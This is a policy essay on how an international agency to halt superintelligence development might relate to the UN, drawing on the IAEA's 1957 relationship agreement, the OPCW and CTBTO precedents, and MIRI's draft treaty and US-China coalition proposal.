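The United States also continued to support ties with the Economic and Social Council. When the council asked for annual reports in 1958, the IAEA's General Conference agreed to provide them, on the initiative of the United States.

### The committee meeting of 29 May 1957

By the spring of 1957, Hammarskjöld's staff and the IAEA's Preparatory Commission had each drafted a version of the relationship agreement. The advisory committee compared the two drafts at a closed meeting in New York on 29 May. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting (Closed)* (1957) lists Brazil, Canada, France, India, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States as the governments present.

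All seven governments had belonged to the twelve-nation group and also sat on the Preparatory Commission. Carlos Bernardes of Brazil, the Commission's president, presented its draft. The same governments were therefore negotiating for both the UN and the agency, and Hammarskjöld and his officials often had to argue the UN's side.

The disputed word "primarily", in the phrase "primarily responsible", came from the Commission's draft of Article I. Martin Hill, a senior UN official for economic and social affairs, objected that the agreements with specialized agencies carefully avoided defining anyone's responsibilities, because their fields overlapped. The International Labour Organization feared that the IAEA would claim responsibility for protecting workers from radiation. Ralph Bunche, one of Hammarskjöld's under-secretaries, reported that the specialized agencies strongly opposed the word.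 He gave the example of teaching about atomic energy in schools, which he thought belonged to UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency.

These agencies already had nuclear work to defend. The UN's food and health agencies had units for nuclear techniques, and UNESCO was about to hold the first international conference on the use of radioisotopes.

The British delegate answered that "primarily" did not mean "exclusively", and that leaving it out would obscure a basic principle. The American delegate agreed, but offered to add a phrase protecting the rights of the specialized agencies. France's delegate admitted that the Statute did not justify the word, but still found it useful because it showed that atomic work should have a centre. Only India's delegate, Arthur Lall, called the word unnecessary. Hammarskjöld acknowledged that most of the committee wanted to keep it, and reserved his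 position.

He got his way on the text. A joint meeting with the Commission on 24 June approved everything except that word, which does not appear in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Relationship Agreement* (1957) of 23 July. In return, Hammarskjöld and Bernardes exchanged the letters on the agency's "leading position", which they based on its "specific purpose", as the IAEA later recorded. The IAEA could claim seniority on nuclear matters, and the labour, health and education agencies kept their programmes.

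Nobody at the meeting proposed a definition of "under the aegis", but several delegates said what they took it to mean. Canada's delegate had no doubt that it implied the UN's "over-all authority". The Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, said the drafters had chosen it to show that the IAEA stood much closer to the UN than the specialized agencies did. Lall used it to make a narrower point, that the agency's responsibility extended only to work within the UN family.

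The Commission wanted equal treatment on agendas, so that Hammarskjöld would have to put the agency's items on the Assembly's provisional agenda just as the agency had to include the UN's items on its own. Hammarskjöld replied that the Charter did not let him accept such an obligation, and he reminded the committee that the agency would work under the UN's aegis. Bunche doubted that the two bodies had to be equal. India, Canada and the United States supported Hammarskjöld, and his version was adopted.

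The committee left "aegis" undefined and kept the words "as specified in this Agreement" beside it. Governments that wanted a strong UN could cite "aegis", while those that wanted an independent agency could cite the qualifying words.

Because the IAEA was refused the title of specialized agency, it did not qualify under Article 96 of the UN Charter to ask the International Court of Justice for advisory opinions. That article lets the General Assembly authorize other UN organs and specialized agencies to request them, and the IAEA was neither. The UN's legal counsel, Constantin Stavropoulos, warned that giving the IAEA the same right by another route might amount to rewriting part of the Charter, and Lall agreed.

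Emelyanov drew the opposite conclusion from the IAEA's closeness to the UN. He argued that because the IAEA was closer to the UN than a specialized agency was, it should not have fewer rights. This was unusual for Moscow, which had insisted in 1955 that the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about the Statute be voluntary. The right at issue here, however, was only to request advisory opinions, which are not binding. The American delegate suggested that the agency put its own questions to the Court, with the Assembly's permission each time. Bernardes asked why the Assembly, if it could give permission for each case, could not give it once for all future cases.

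Bernardes's view prevailed, and in November the UN General Assembly gave the IAEA a standing authorization to request advisory opinions from the Court. The Charter mentions this right only for UN organs and specialized agencies, and the IAEA was neither. The authorization excluded questions about the agency's relations with UN bodies, so the agency could not take the disputes that had occupied the committee that day to the Court.

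The clauses on the Security Council caused hardly any argument. Bernardes proposed making the agency's right to withhold confidential information "subject to the provisions of Article IX". He presented this as a clarification, and the committee accepted it with no recorded debate. The change gave the Council a claim to the agency's confidential information. In 1957 the agency had no inspectors and no secrets important enough to dispute. Governments negotiating over AI facilities would be unlikely to accept such a clause so quickly.

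### Which of these interests remain

Governments have not yet had to declare positions on a halt agency's place in the UN system, so the comparison has to rest on their interests.

In the 1950s, disputes over European colonial rule and apartheid drove the Western demand for autonomy. The colonial empires are now almost entirely gone, and South Africa ended apartheid in 1994. But governments could easily want to keep a technical agency out of unrelated political fights again. Those that oppose each other over Gaza or Ukraine would have the same reason to keep those conflicts out of an AI inspectorate.

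The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, now both have the motive that Fischer ascribes to the Soviet Union. A permanent member that expects to be outvoted in an agency will want the response to a violation to stay with the Security Council, where it has a veto. In the 1950s this was mainly a Soviet worry. The United States could usually count on a majority and cast no veto until 1970, but it has vetoed resolutions often since then. The government on Taiwan, an American ally, held China's seat until 1971, when Beijing took it over.

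Developing countries would have some of the same reasons to prefer the General Assembly that they had in the 1950s. At the 1956 conference, India's delegate Homi Bhabha objected that safeguards would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the states that received help. A board of technologically advanced countries deciding who may train powerful AI systems would invite the same objection, and the Assembly now has more than twice as many members as it did then. The 1950s bargain offered developing countries reactors, training and medical isotopes in exchange for inspection. A halt agency would have nothing comparable to offer unless its founders added a way to share the benefits of the AI they still allowed.

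The dispute over "primarily" could return if the founders of an AI halt agency defined its field too broadly. UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, both work on AI and would have reason to resist a new agency with primary responsibility for all of it. They would have less reason to resist one whose only task was to prevent superintelligence.

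Uranium producers got places in the first drafting group because they supplied a scarce material, and the countries that make advanced chips and chip-making machines could claim the same importance today. But the 1956 Statute limited founding membership to states in the UN or its specialized agencies, a formula the United States commonly used to keep out Communist China. If a halt agency copied that rule, it would exclude Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC.

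## The case for giving an AI halt agency a similar agreement

The main attraction of the 1957 arrangement is that it separates deciding whether a state has broken the rules from deciding what to do about it. If a halt agency's board decided by majority vote with no veto, as the IAEA's does, it could find the United States or China in breach over that country's objection. In the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose, the executive council's "proactive" decisions would initially need both countries' consent.

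A finding that a state had failed the agency's checks would be useful even if the Security Council did not act on it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the few countries whose companies make advanced AI chips refuse to sell them to states that fail an international agency's checks. A majority finding by an international board would justify refusing to sell better than one government's intelligence would.

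The agreement would also give the agency a permanent channel to the Security Council, the only body that can bind states outside the agency's treaty. A state outside the treaty could invite developers to build there and become what Belfield calls a "compute haven". Any UN member can already bring a threat to peace to the Council's attention, so the Council might hear of the case anyway. But the agreement would require the agency to report it, and the agency could not drop that duty to please a powerful member. The Council would also receive evidence from inspectors who work for no single government.

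This contact can become routine. In January 2026, the Council was still receiving monthly briefings on Syria's dealings with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to UN News' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). By then, the government that built the weapons had fallen and its successor had promised to cooperate.

A formal agreement with the UN might also make a halt more acceptable to states that did not draft it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues also warn that rivals will consider an AI agreement unfair if it locks in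 one country's lead. A yearly report to the General Assembly would at least let every government question the agency in public.

Even with a hearing, states would remain unequal. Non-nuclear states have long objected that the Security Council's permanent members keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes. A halt would be easier to defend on this point because it would forbid superintelligence to everyone, though the leading countries would still keep the chips and models they already had.

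The last benefit is administrative. A new inspectorate needs pensions, travel documents and a way to settle staff disputes, and the IAEA's agreement provides for cooperation with the UN on all three. The *Agreement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (CTBTO) and the UN Development Programme goes further. It provides for the programme to supply operational support to the commission, which had already concluded its own relationship agreement with the UN. A coalition could hire such services elsewhere, but getting them through the UN would be a useful convenience for an agency that had to start work quickly.

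### Who has proposed an IAEA for AI

Academics, companies and political leaders, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, began calling for an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023. Most detailed proposals since then would regulate advanced AI rather than stop it.

Belfield's International AI Agency would set safety standards, inspect data centres and share the benefits of AI. Its purpose would be to promote the development of the most capable models and make that development safe. The agency would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes and the series of AI summits that began in 2023. Belfield's five-step plan includes no agreement with the UN. Belfield expects the members to be American allies and not to include China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency would have little to gain from a Security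 Council where China has a veto.

Belfield also describes a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for another regulator, which would certify countries' regulatory systems instead of inspecting companies and facilities. It would be modeled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization, which are UN specialized agencies.

Mark Robinson, who has worked on the ITER fusion project and at the European Southern Observatory, gives the UN a larger role. In a 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he proposed an International AI Agency convened by the UN. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) summarizes the plan as a new "Grand Bargain", with immediate talks between the United States and China to establish a first version of the agency by 2028. The blog RCN America DC (2025) describes a slower sequence, in which the two countries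 might agree by 2028 on the use of AI in nuclear command systems and later expand that agreement into an agency. The agency would start with about 70 staff, a director general and a Board of Governors. Both accounts describe a plan to govern AI rather than halt it.

Gomes comes closest to copying the IAEA's referral procedure. A state or company that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring. If it kept breaking them, it would lose its certification and with it some access to approved computing infrastructure. Serious or repeated violations would go to "a multilateral enforcement body", which need not be the Security Council. The scheme is meant to keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, available under safeguards built into chips, so it too is a proposal for regulation rather than a halt.

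*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily stop all training above a set amount of computation, using limits built into hardware, a registry of chips, export controls and production quotas. The paper cites the IAEA and the OPCW as precedents, but it concentrates on the controls and leaves study of the diplomatic groundwork to other researchers. MIRI's draft treaty and its coalition agreement also call for a halt.

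Some of the arguments for a regulator do not apply to a halt agency. Belfield proposes rewarding compliant states with access to chips for training new models, but a halt agency could offer this only for training below its limits. Its inspectors would, however, have a simpler question to answer.

### Whether AI is too intangible to inspect

Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is software, which is hard to detect and easy to copy, whereas uranium is a physical material. Hatz adds that AI has uses across the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its risks.

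Belfield answers that training a model is a tangible process, even if the trained model may be intangible. If 2024 trends continue, the largest training run in 2030 would use tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Only a few of the world's richest companies could afford it. Some chipmaking steps involve only one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

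Physical goods can still be smuggled. Gomes cites a network that falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up in 2025. But IAEA inspectors face the same problem with nuclear equipment, so smuggling is not unique to AI.

The objection is much stronger once a model exists, because its weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a file that anyone can copy. Gomes compares them to encryption software, which the United States tried and failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. An agency that stepped in after training would have little left to control. A halt agency would try to prevent the training, which needs chips and a power supply that the agency could find.

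*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, but that checking what an AI system can do requires an inspector as capable as the system. This is a serious problem for a regulator, which has to judge whether a powerful system is safe enough to use. A halt agency would mostly count chips and measure computation, so the IAEA is a better template for it than for the regulators that more often invoke it.

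The advantage would shrink if developers learned to train dangerous systems with few chips or with chips scattered over many sites. Belfield concedes that the whole scheme would then be much less attractive. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly test a broad range of abilities to see how much capability developers get from a given amount of computation, and revise the threshold accordingly. They would also add a wide safety margin because such tests are imprecise. The agency would therefore still need staff who understood the most advanced AI.

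### How two later agencies adapted the agreement

Agencies that do not regulate uranium can use the same form of agreement with the UN. The OPCW inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), governments modelled it on the IAEA. The CTBTO commission prepares for a ban on nuclear tests. Both have relationship agreements with the UN that follow the outline of the IAEA's 1957 agreement but change its terms on reporting and autonomy. The OPCW's agreement is annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001), and the CTBTO commission's is annexed to the General Assembly's *Agreement to regulate the relationship* (2000).

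| | IAEA (1957) | OPCW (2001) | CTBTO commission (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | "Autonomous", "under the aegis of" the UN | "Independent, autonomous", "in relationship to" the UN | An "entity in working relationship with" the UN |
| Routine reports | To the General Assembly at every regular session | To the Assembly and Security Council regularly, "as appropriate" and as its Executive Council mandates | Optional |
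| Breaches it must report | Any non-compliance | Cases of particular gravity | None |
| Who can request confidential information | Security Council | Security Council or General Assembly | The UN, which must keep it confidential |
| UN policies | Must conform to those on disarmament | Must have "due regard" to those on disarmament | Must have "due regard" to those that further the Charter's purposes |

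The OPCW's negotiators dropped the ambiguous word "aegis" and added "independent". They also gave the organization more control over what it reports by requiring its Executive Council to authorize both the Director-General's reports to the UN and the information the Director-General gives at a Security Council meeting. Grave cases reach the Security Council and the General Assembly through the UN Secretary-General.

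For a halt agency, the IAEA's duty to report any non-compliance would be safer than the OPCW's duty to report only particularly grave cases. Under the OPCW's rule, a board that wanted to protect a member could admit a breach but deny that it was grave enough to report. A single unauthorized training run might also be enough to produce the system that the treaty was meant to prevent.

The OPCW agreement has a useful provision that the 1957 text lacks. If someone allegedly uses chemical weapons in a state outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW must cooperate closely with the Secretary-General and make its resources available on request. Its experts can therefore help investigate in states where the OPCW has no treaty rights of its own. A halt agency would need similar authority to help investigate a data centre in a country that had refused to join, although the country would still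 have to let the investigators in.

The OPCW has a wider duty to provide information than the IAEA because both the Assembly and the Security Council can request it. But the OPCW provides information only "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention", which has its own rules on secrecy. The CTBTO commission's agreement has the same kind of limit.

That agreement has no referral clause because the commission was only preparing for a treaty that had not entered into force. It was the UN's first relationship agreement with a preparatory commission, according to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission and the United Nations conclude an agreement*. States that had signed a halt treaty could likewise link a temporary body to the UN while waiting for enough ratifications.

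The commission's agreement took effect in June 2000, about six months after the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange it. The OPCW's took more than four years from the Assembly's request in May 1997. A halt agency should not have to wait that long for its duty to report breaches, so its founders would do well to put that duty in the founding treaty as well as the relationship agreement, as the IAEA's founders did.

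### The case for a closer tie

Some advocates want the UN itself to take on more of AI governance. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls the UN "the most universal, authoritative, and representative intergovernmental organization" and objects that "small cliques" of countries are writing AI rules for themselves. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the report.

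The report proposes a global platform that would work under a General Assembly mandate "to ensure its legitimacy and representativeness". The platform would draw on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, set standards, coordinate the UN bodies that deal with AI and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". The report also recommends emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of models and freezing financial flows. These procedures would allow temporary stops, but the report does not propose a ban on superintelligence.

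An Assembly mandate would give every state an equal vote on the platform's design, while a treaty creating the agency might not. But the Assembly cannot require a state to admit inspectors. The report indirectly acknowledges this by suggesting that international conventions could gradually create obligations for states. Governments that wanted a binding halt would therefore have to negotiate a treaty anyway, and a majority in the Assembly could later change the mandate of the body meant to enforce the halt.

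A subsidiary of the Security Council would have more power from the start than an agency created by treaty. The Council could order every UN member to admit its inspectors, as it ordered Iraq to do in 1991. The Soviet Union made a similar case for Council control of atomic energy in 1954. Such a body would suit an emergency in which states had no time to ratify a treaty. But any permanent member could veto its creation and, later, any change to its powers that needed a new resolution.

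### How the agency would fit with the UN's AI work

The UN already has two bodies devoted to AI, which grew out of a 2024 expert report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 with the support of all member states, according to UN Geneva (2025).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for governments. Guterres announced in February 2026 that its 40 experts had been confirmed, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). On 19 June, the Assembly held a briefing on the panel's work, and the United Nations (2026) has published a transcript.

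The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* records that it first met in July 2026, with thousands of participants and four themes. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share experience, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a "UN-anchored" roadmap for the meetings, with a fixed sequence of priorities. This would make the meetings more orderly but would not give them power over anyone.

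Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) observes that the new bodies cannot enforce the agenda they help to set and may not keep up with the technology. A speaker at the first Dialogue said that new models appear "not in years but in months", according to a UN transcript. The UN will assess both bodies in 2028.

Older UN agencies also work on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) develops technical standards and runs a yearly summit. The 2025 summit had more than 11,000 participants and 53 UN partners, according to ITU's *AI for Good*. UNESCO has issued a recommendation on the ethics of AI and helps governments judge how ready they are to apply it.

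None of these bodies inspects data centres or decides whether a state has broken a treaty, so a halt agency would duplicate little of their work. It could use the scientific panel's assessments when revising its limits on computation, though it would need its own experts for urgent or secret questions. The ITU might develop standards for devices that measure chip use. The Global Dialogue could discuss the agency's yearly report, but suspected violations would have to go to the Security Council.

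The 1957 agreement sets out how to divide such work. Article XI commits the IAEA to cooperate in UN measures to prevent duplication and to join the committee that coordinates UN agencies, but leaves it to act under its own Statute. A halt agency could accept the same terms without giving a committee control of its inspections.

### An illustration: three articles redrafted

The drafts below illustrate how the 1957 text might change for a halt agency. They assume that the agency's founding treaty has matching provisions, because an agreement with the UN could not give the agency's board or inspectors powers they lacked under the treaty.

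**Article I.1 (the agency's role)**

> The United Nations recognizes the Agency as the body responsible, under its founding treaty, for verifying that no State, company or other person develops superintelligence. This responsibility does not extend to other work on artificial intelligence. Nothing in this Agreement limits the powers of the United Nations under the Charter.

This version replaces the broad field of peaceful atomic energy with a single task, so the agency could not use the agreement to claim authority over ordinary AI. It also omits "aegis", as the OPCW's agreement does. Omitting the word would remove a suggestion of closeness to the UN, but it would also leave governments one less ambiguity to exploit. The neighbouring paragraph that calls the IAEA autonomous could stay unchanged.

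**Article III.2 (reporting breaches)**

> The Agency shall report to the Security Council and the General Assembly, within seven days, any finding by its Board that a State has breached the founding treaty or that the Agency cannot verify the State's compliance. If the Board has not voted within thirty days of receiving an inspection report, the Director General shall send the report's conclusions to the Security Council. The Agency shall also notify the Council of credible evidence that a State outside the treaty is developing superintelligence, and shall help investigate if the Secretary-General asks.

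The first sentence turns the IAEA's disputed discretion to refer cases it cannot verify into a duty with a deadline. A state could no longer avoid referral by keeping inspectors away from the evidence. The second sentence prevents a divided board from keeping a case from the Council, but it also draws the Director General into politics and will sometimes send the Council a suspicion that later proves unfounded. The third adapts the OPCW's provision on states outside its convention, but lets the agency alert the Council without waiting for a request, which the OPCW cannot do.

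**Article IX (information for the Security Council)**

> At the Security Council's request, the Agency shall provide the information and assistance that the Council needs to maintain or restore international peace and security. The Agency may withhold model weights, source code and chip designs. If it does, it shall let experts appointed jointly by the Agency and the Council examine them at a secure site. The United Nations shall keep secret any information the Agency marks as confidential.

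This draft keeps the Council's right to information but exempts the material that would most help a rival build a prohibited system. Experts could still check the evidence behind a finding without taking copies away. Its final sentence adds a promise of secrecy taken from the CTBTO commission's agreement.

These limits would bind the UN only in its dealings with the agency. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council could still order the state hosting a data centre to hand over the same material, and Article 103 gives that order priority over the state's other treaty obligations.

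## The case for a coalition led by the United States and China

An agency must exist before it can sign a relationship agreement, and governments need time to found one with many members. MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty for such an agency alongside the September 2025 book. Two months later, they proposed a halt that the United States and China would run themselves.

### A council of two governments

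In the later text, the coalition agreement, Scher and colleagues give the main decisions to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy and the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites, and appoints and can recall the Director-General. The Director-General runs the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the limits. Either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. Other states may join the coalition, and each sends a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict, but they have no vote on the Council.

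Scher and colleagues give two reasons for starting with a small coalition. The United States and China lead in AI, so no halt could work without them. And the fewer governments that have to approve a change, the faster the coalition can revise its rules. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a limit that is safe now may soon be too high. The two governments could amend the whole agreement by agreeing with each other, whereas an amendment to the IAEA's Statute needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two thirds of all member states.

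The two countries would also do much of the checking. The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. The Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered, and each government also investigates with its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues take this approach from the US-Soviet arms treaties, in which each side checked the other's compliance.

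A council made up only of the United States and China could not find either country in breach without that country's vote. Either country could also refuse a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, on its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence to detect cheating by the other and on the threat of retaliation to deter it.

The commentary on Article III likens the Executive Council to "the NPT's Board of Governors". The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such board, so the drafters presumably mean the IAEA's, which is only slightly similar because it is far larger and has no vetoes. The IAEA is a better precedent for handling Taiwan, which accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the coalition. It would let inspectors into TSMC's factories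 without settling Taiwan's status.

The UN has a small part in the design. According to the commentary on disputes, the Executive Council's recommendations may go to the General Assembly and the Security Council, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the coalition has no duty to report to either organ, and the text does not provide for a relationship agreement.

### What the earlier draft treaty proposed

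*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with organs much like those of the IAEA and the OPCW. A yearly conference of all members would elect members to ten of the 15 seats on the Executive Council, spread by region. The Security Council's five permanent members would hold the other five. The Soviet Union asked for the same guarantee on the IAEA's Board in 1955 and did not get it.

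These permanent seats carry no veto, so eight members could order an inspection in the United States or China, or find either country in violation. In an August 2025 talk on the work, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described a body modeled on the IAEA and mentioned the US-Soviet treaties as an alternative. By November the team had moved much closer to the US-Soviet model.

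| | Draft treaty (September 2025) | Coalition agreement (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states, five of them permanent members of the Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Its decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Yearly conference of all members | Yes, with one vote each | No |
| Verification | By the agency | By member states, above all the United States and China, with the Technical Body coordinating |
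| Details of declared training runs | The agency keeps them secret unless it finds a violation | The Technical Body shares them with the United States and China |
| Budget | All members pay | Council members pay |
| Amendments | Any member can block them | Council members decide alone |

The paper defends the small council but does not compare it with the earlier one. The drafters have said elsewhere that they moved away from a highly centralized authority because they wanted a body that helps states coordinate, and that they left most of the verification work to key members with their own intelligence services. They regard the switch from "treaty" to "agreement" as mostly rhetorical.

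This explains the change in who inspects, but not the change from majority votes to consensus. The likely reason for the second change is that neither the United States nor China would join a council that could outvote it. Scher and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that the Security Council's permanent members and other powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests.

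The paper allows for more Council members, especially states with power over AI development. MIRI has since become less definite about adding members, and its 2026 summary describes a Council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China.

### Whether rivals could run a halt together

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that the United States and China would cooperate on a halt, despite distrusting each other, if both governments expected superintelligence to kill their populations. It compares this to wartime alliances between rivals who faced a common enemy. Britain and the United States fought Germany alongside the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan.

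The essay also argues that nuclear nonproliferation is a poor guide to a halt, because nonproliferation keeps a dangerous technology from spreading to more countries, while a halt has to stop the superpowers too. This is a fair criticism of the IAEA template, since the agency's strictest safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons. It therefore has little experience restraining the countries that lead in the technology.

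The wartime comparison also has weaknesses, some of which MIRI concedes. Coalitions last only as long as the threat, and the danger from AI is less visible than an invading army. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, but the alliance with the Soviet Union broke down within a few years of victory. A successful halt would also make the danger look smaller each year. And the Allies were not tempted to become the threat they were fighting, whereas either member of this coalition might come to believe that it could build superintelligence safely and win.

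### Force without the Security Council

Both MIRI texts have almost the same article on enforcement, which is also reproduced separately in *Article XII*, from If Anyone Builds It. The article lets a member state take "Protective Actions" against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, when credible evidence shows that they are developing superintelligence or are about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying data centres. Except in emergencies, the state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must explain it publicly and stop once the threat has ended.

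The state does not need permission beforehand, but the Executive Council reviews the action and can respond if it was unjustified. A majority of 15 states would make that judgement under the draft treaty, whereas the coalition agreement would let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

The legal objection is that the UN Charter forbids most of this. Article 2(4) prohibits force against other states, and the two main exceptions are action authorized by the Security Council and self-defence. MIRI relies on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". It argues that superintelligence would threaten everyone so gravely and quickly that states may have to defend themselves before an attack occurs. Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that is still developing. A training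 run is not an armed attack, and nobody knows in advance which run would produce a system capable of one.

In the closest nuclear precedent, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence against a weapon that Iraq might later build. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter.

The agreement cannot remove this problem by declaring that Protective Actions are not aggression, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. A member could arguably consent in advance to limited action on its own territory, but a state that never joined has not consented. The legal case for Protective Actions is therefore weakest against non-member states, which Article XII is partly meant to stop.

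Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, which show mainly that states do such things. They cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but it gives powers to the Security Council, not to individual governments. The Council did impose the UN sanctions on Iran that they cite, but it did not authorize their other examples, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025.

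Their practical argument is better. Governments that understood the danger would probably use force whatever the treaty said, so writing down the conditions for it is safer. Potential violators would know what to expect, and states would find it harder to use AI as a pretext for seizing territory or overthrowing a government. This might justify the article as policy, but it does not make using force lawful.

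The same objection does not apply to most of the coalition's other tools. A government can generally refuse to sell chips or deny visas without asking the Security Council. If the United States and China both wanted military action, they could request authorization from the Council, where only France, Russia and the United Kingdom could still veto it. The coalition could therefore firmly require an appeal to the Council before taking military action, with a narrow exception for emergencies, and lose little when its two leaders agreed.

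### The states left out

Homi Bhabha's objection to "23 gentlemen in Vienna" would apply more strongly to a council of two, whose powers would reach well into other countries' research. A French company planning a run of more than 10^22 operations (about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips) would have to submit its code and data, then wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run under rules on which France had no vote.

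France would also have no vote on changes to those rules. Members may suggest amendments, but the Executive Council need not adopt them, and the Council's own amendments take effect as soon as Council members agree. A state that objected could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

The coalition could soften the two countries' control without giving up much speed. The Council can already invite other states to its discussions, show them sensitive information, and admit new members. The agreement also provides for a review conference every three years. But Washington and Beijing still make the final decision in each case. A stronger concession would be to let a wider group vote on lasting changes, such as permanent bans on some kinds of research, while the two countries kept the power to tighten limits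 in an emergency.

The IAEA's history partly supports starting with a small group of states, since the 1956 conference adopted the twelve-nation draft of the agency's Statute with few changes. But that draft included elected seats on the Board and a general conference in which every member had a vote, and the coalition agreement has neither.

States that stayed out altogether would be harder to reach, since a treaty does not bind a country that has not accepted it. Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition reward members with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and threaten holdouts with economic sanctions and visa bans. They expect nearly every state to join. They estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the next-closest country would catch up with the two leaders in a couple of years.

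Pressure might work about as well as a legal obligation against a country that has to import its chips. With the United States and China both in the coalition, few such countries could replace the supply they lost. But the coalition would need Taiwan and the Netherlands to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, and neither has a seat on the Council. The Dutch government in particular could ask for a seat in return.

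### Whether the coalition could sign a relationship agreement later

The UN Charter would not prevent the coalition from starting on its own and joining the UN system later. The UN has signed a relationship agreement even with the CTBTO commission, which is provisional, and the coalition would have a staff, a head and a budget. Article III has no clause on making treaties with other organizations, but the two Council members could add one by agreement.

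The United States and China would have a reason to seek a relationship agreement with the United Nations once a serious holdout appeared, because the Security Council could order that state to comply and the coalition could not. The General Assembly would have to approve the agreement, which would give the states left out of the founding a vote. Those states could demand elected seats or a yearly conference in exchange for their approval.

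Some of the coalition's terms would be difficult to reconcile with the 1957 model. If the Security Council could request confidential information, France, Russia and the United Kingdom might see material that the coalition would otherwise share in full only with its two leaders. The UN would find it hard to endorse a body whose founding text authorizes force without the Council's approval, so the agreement would at least have to state that the Charter prevails. A duty to report violations would in practice apply only to other countries, because neither leader could be found in breach without its consent.

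The larger risk is that the United States and China would never link the agency to the UN. After running the halt alone for several years, they might see little reason to share control of it. Other states would have the most influence before they joined, when they could insist on a clause like Article XVI of the IAEA's Statute, which provided from the start for an agreement with the UN.

### US-China talks and the Manchester Compact in late 2026

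The United States and China, which would have to found the coalition, are now discussing AI, but not a halt. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control.

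US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

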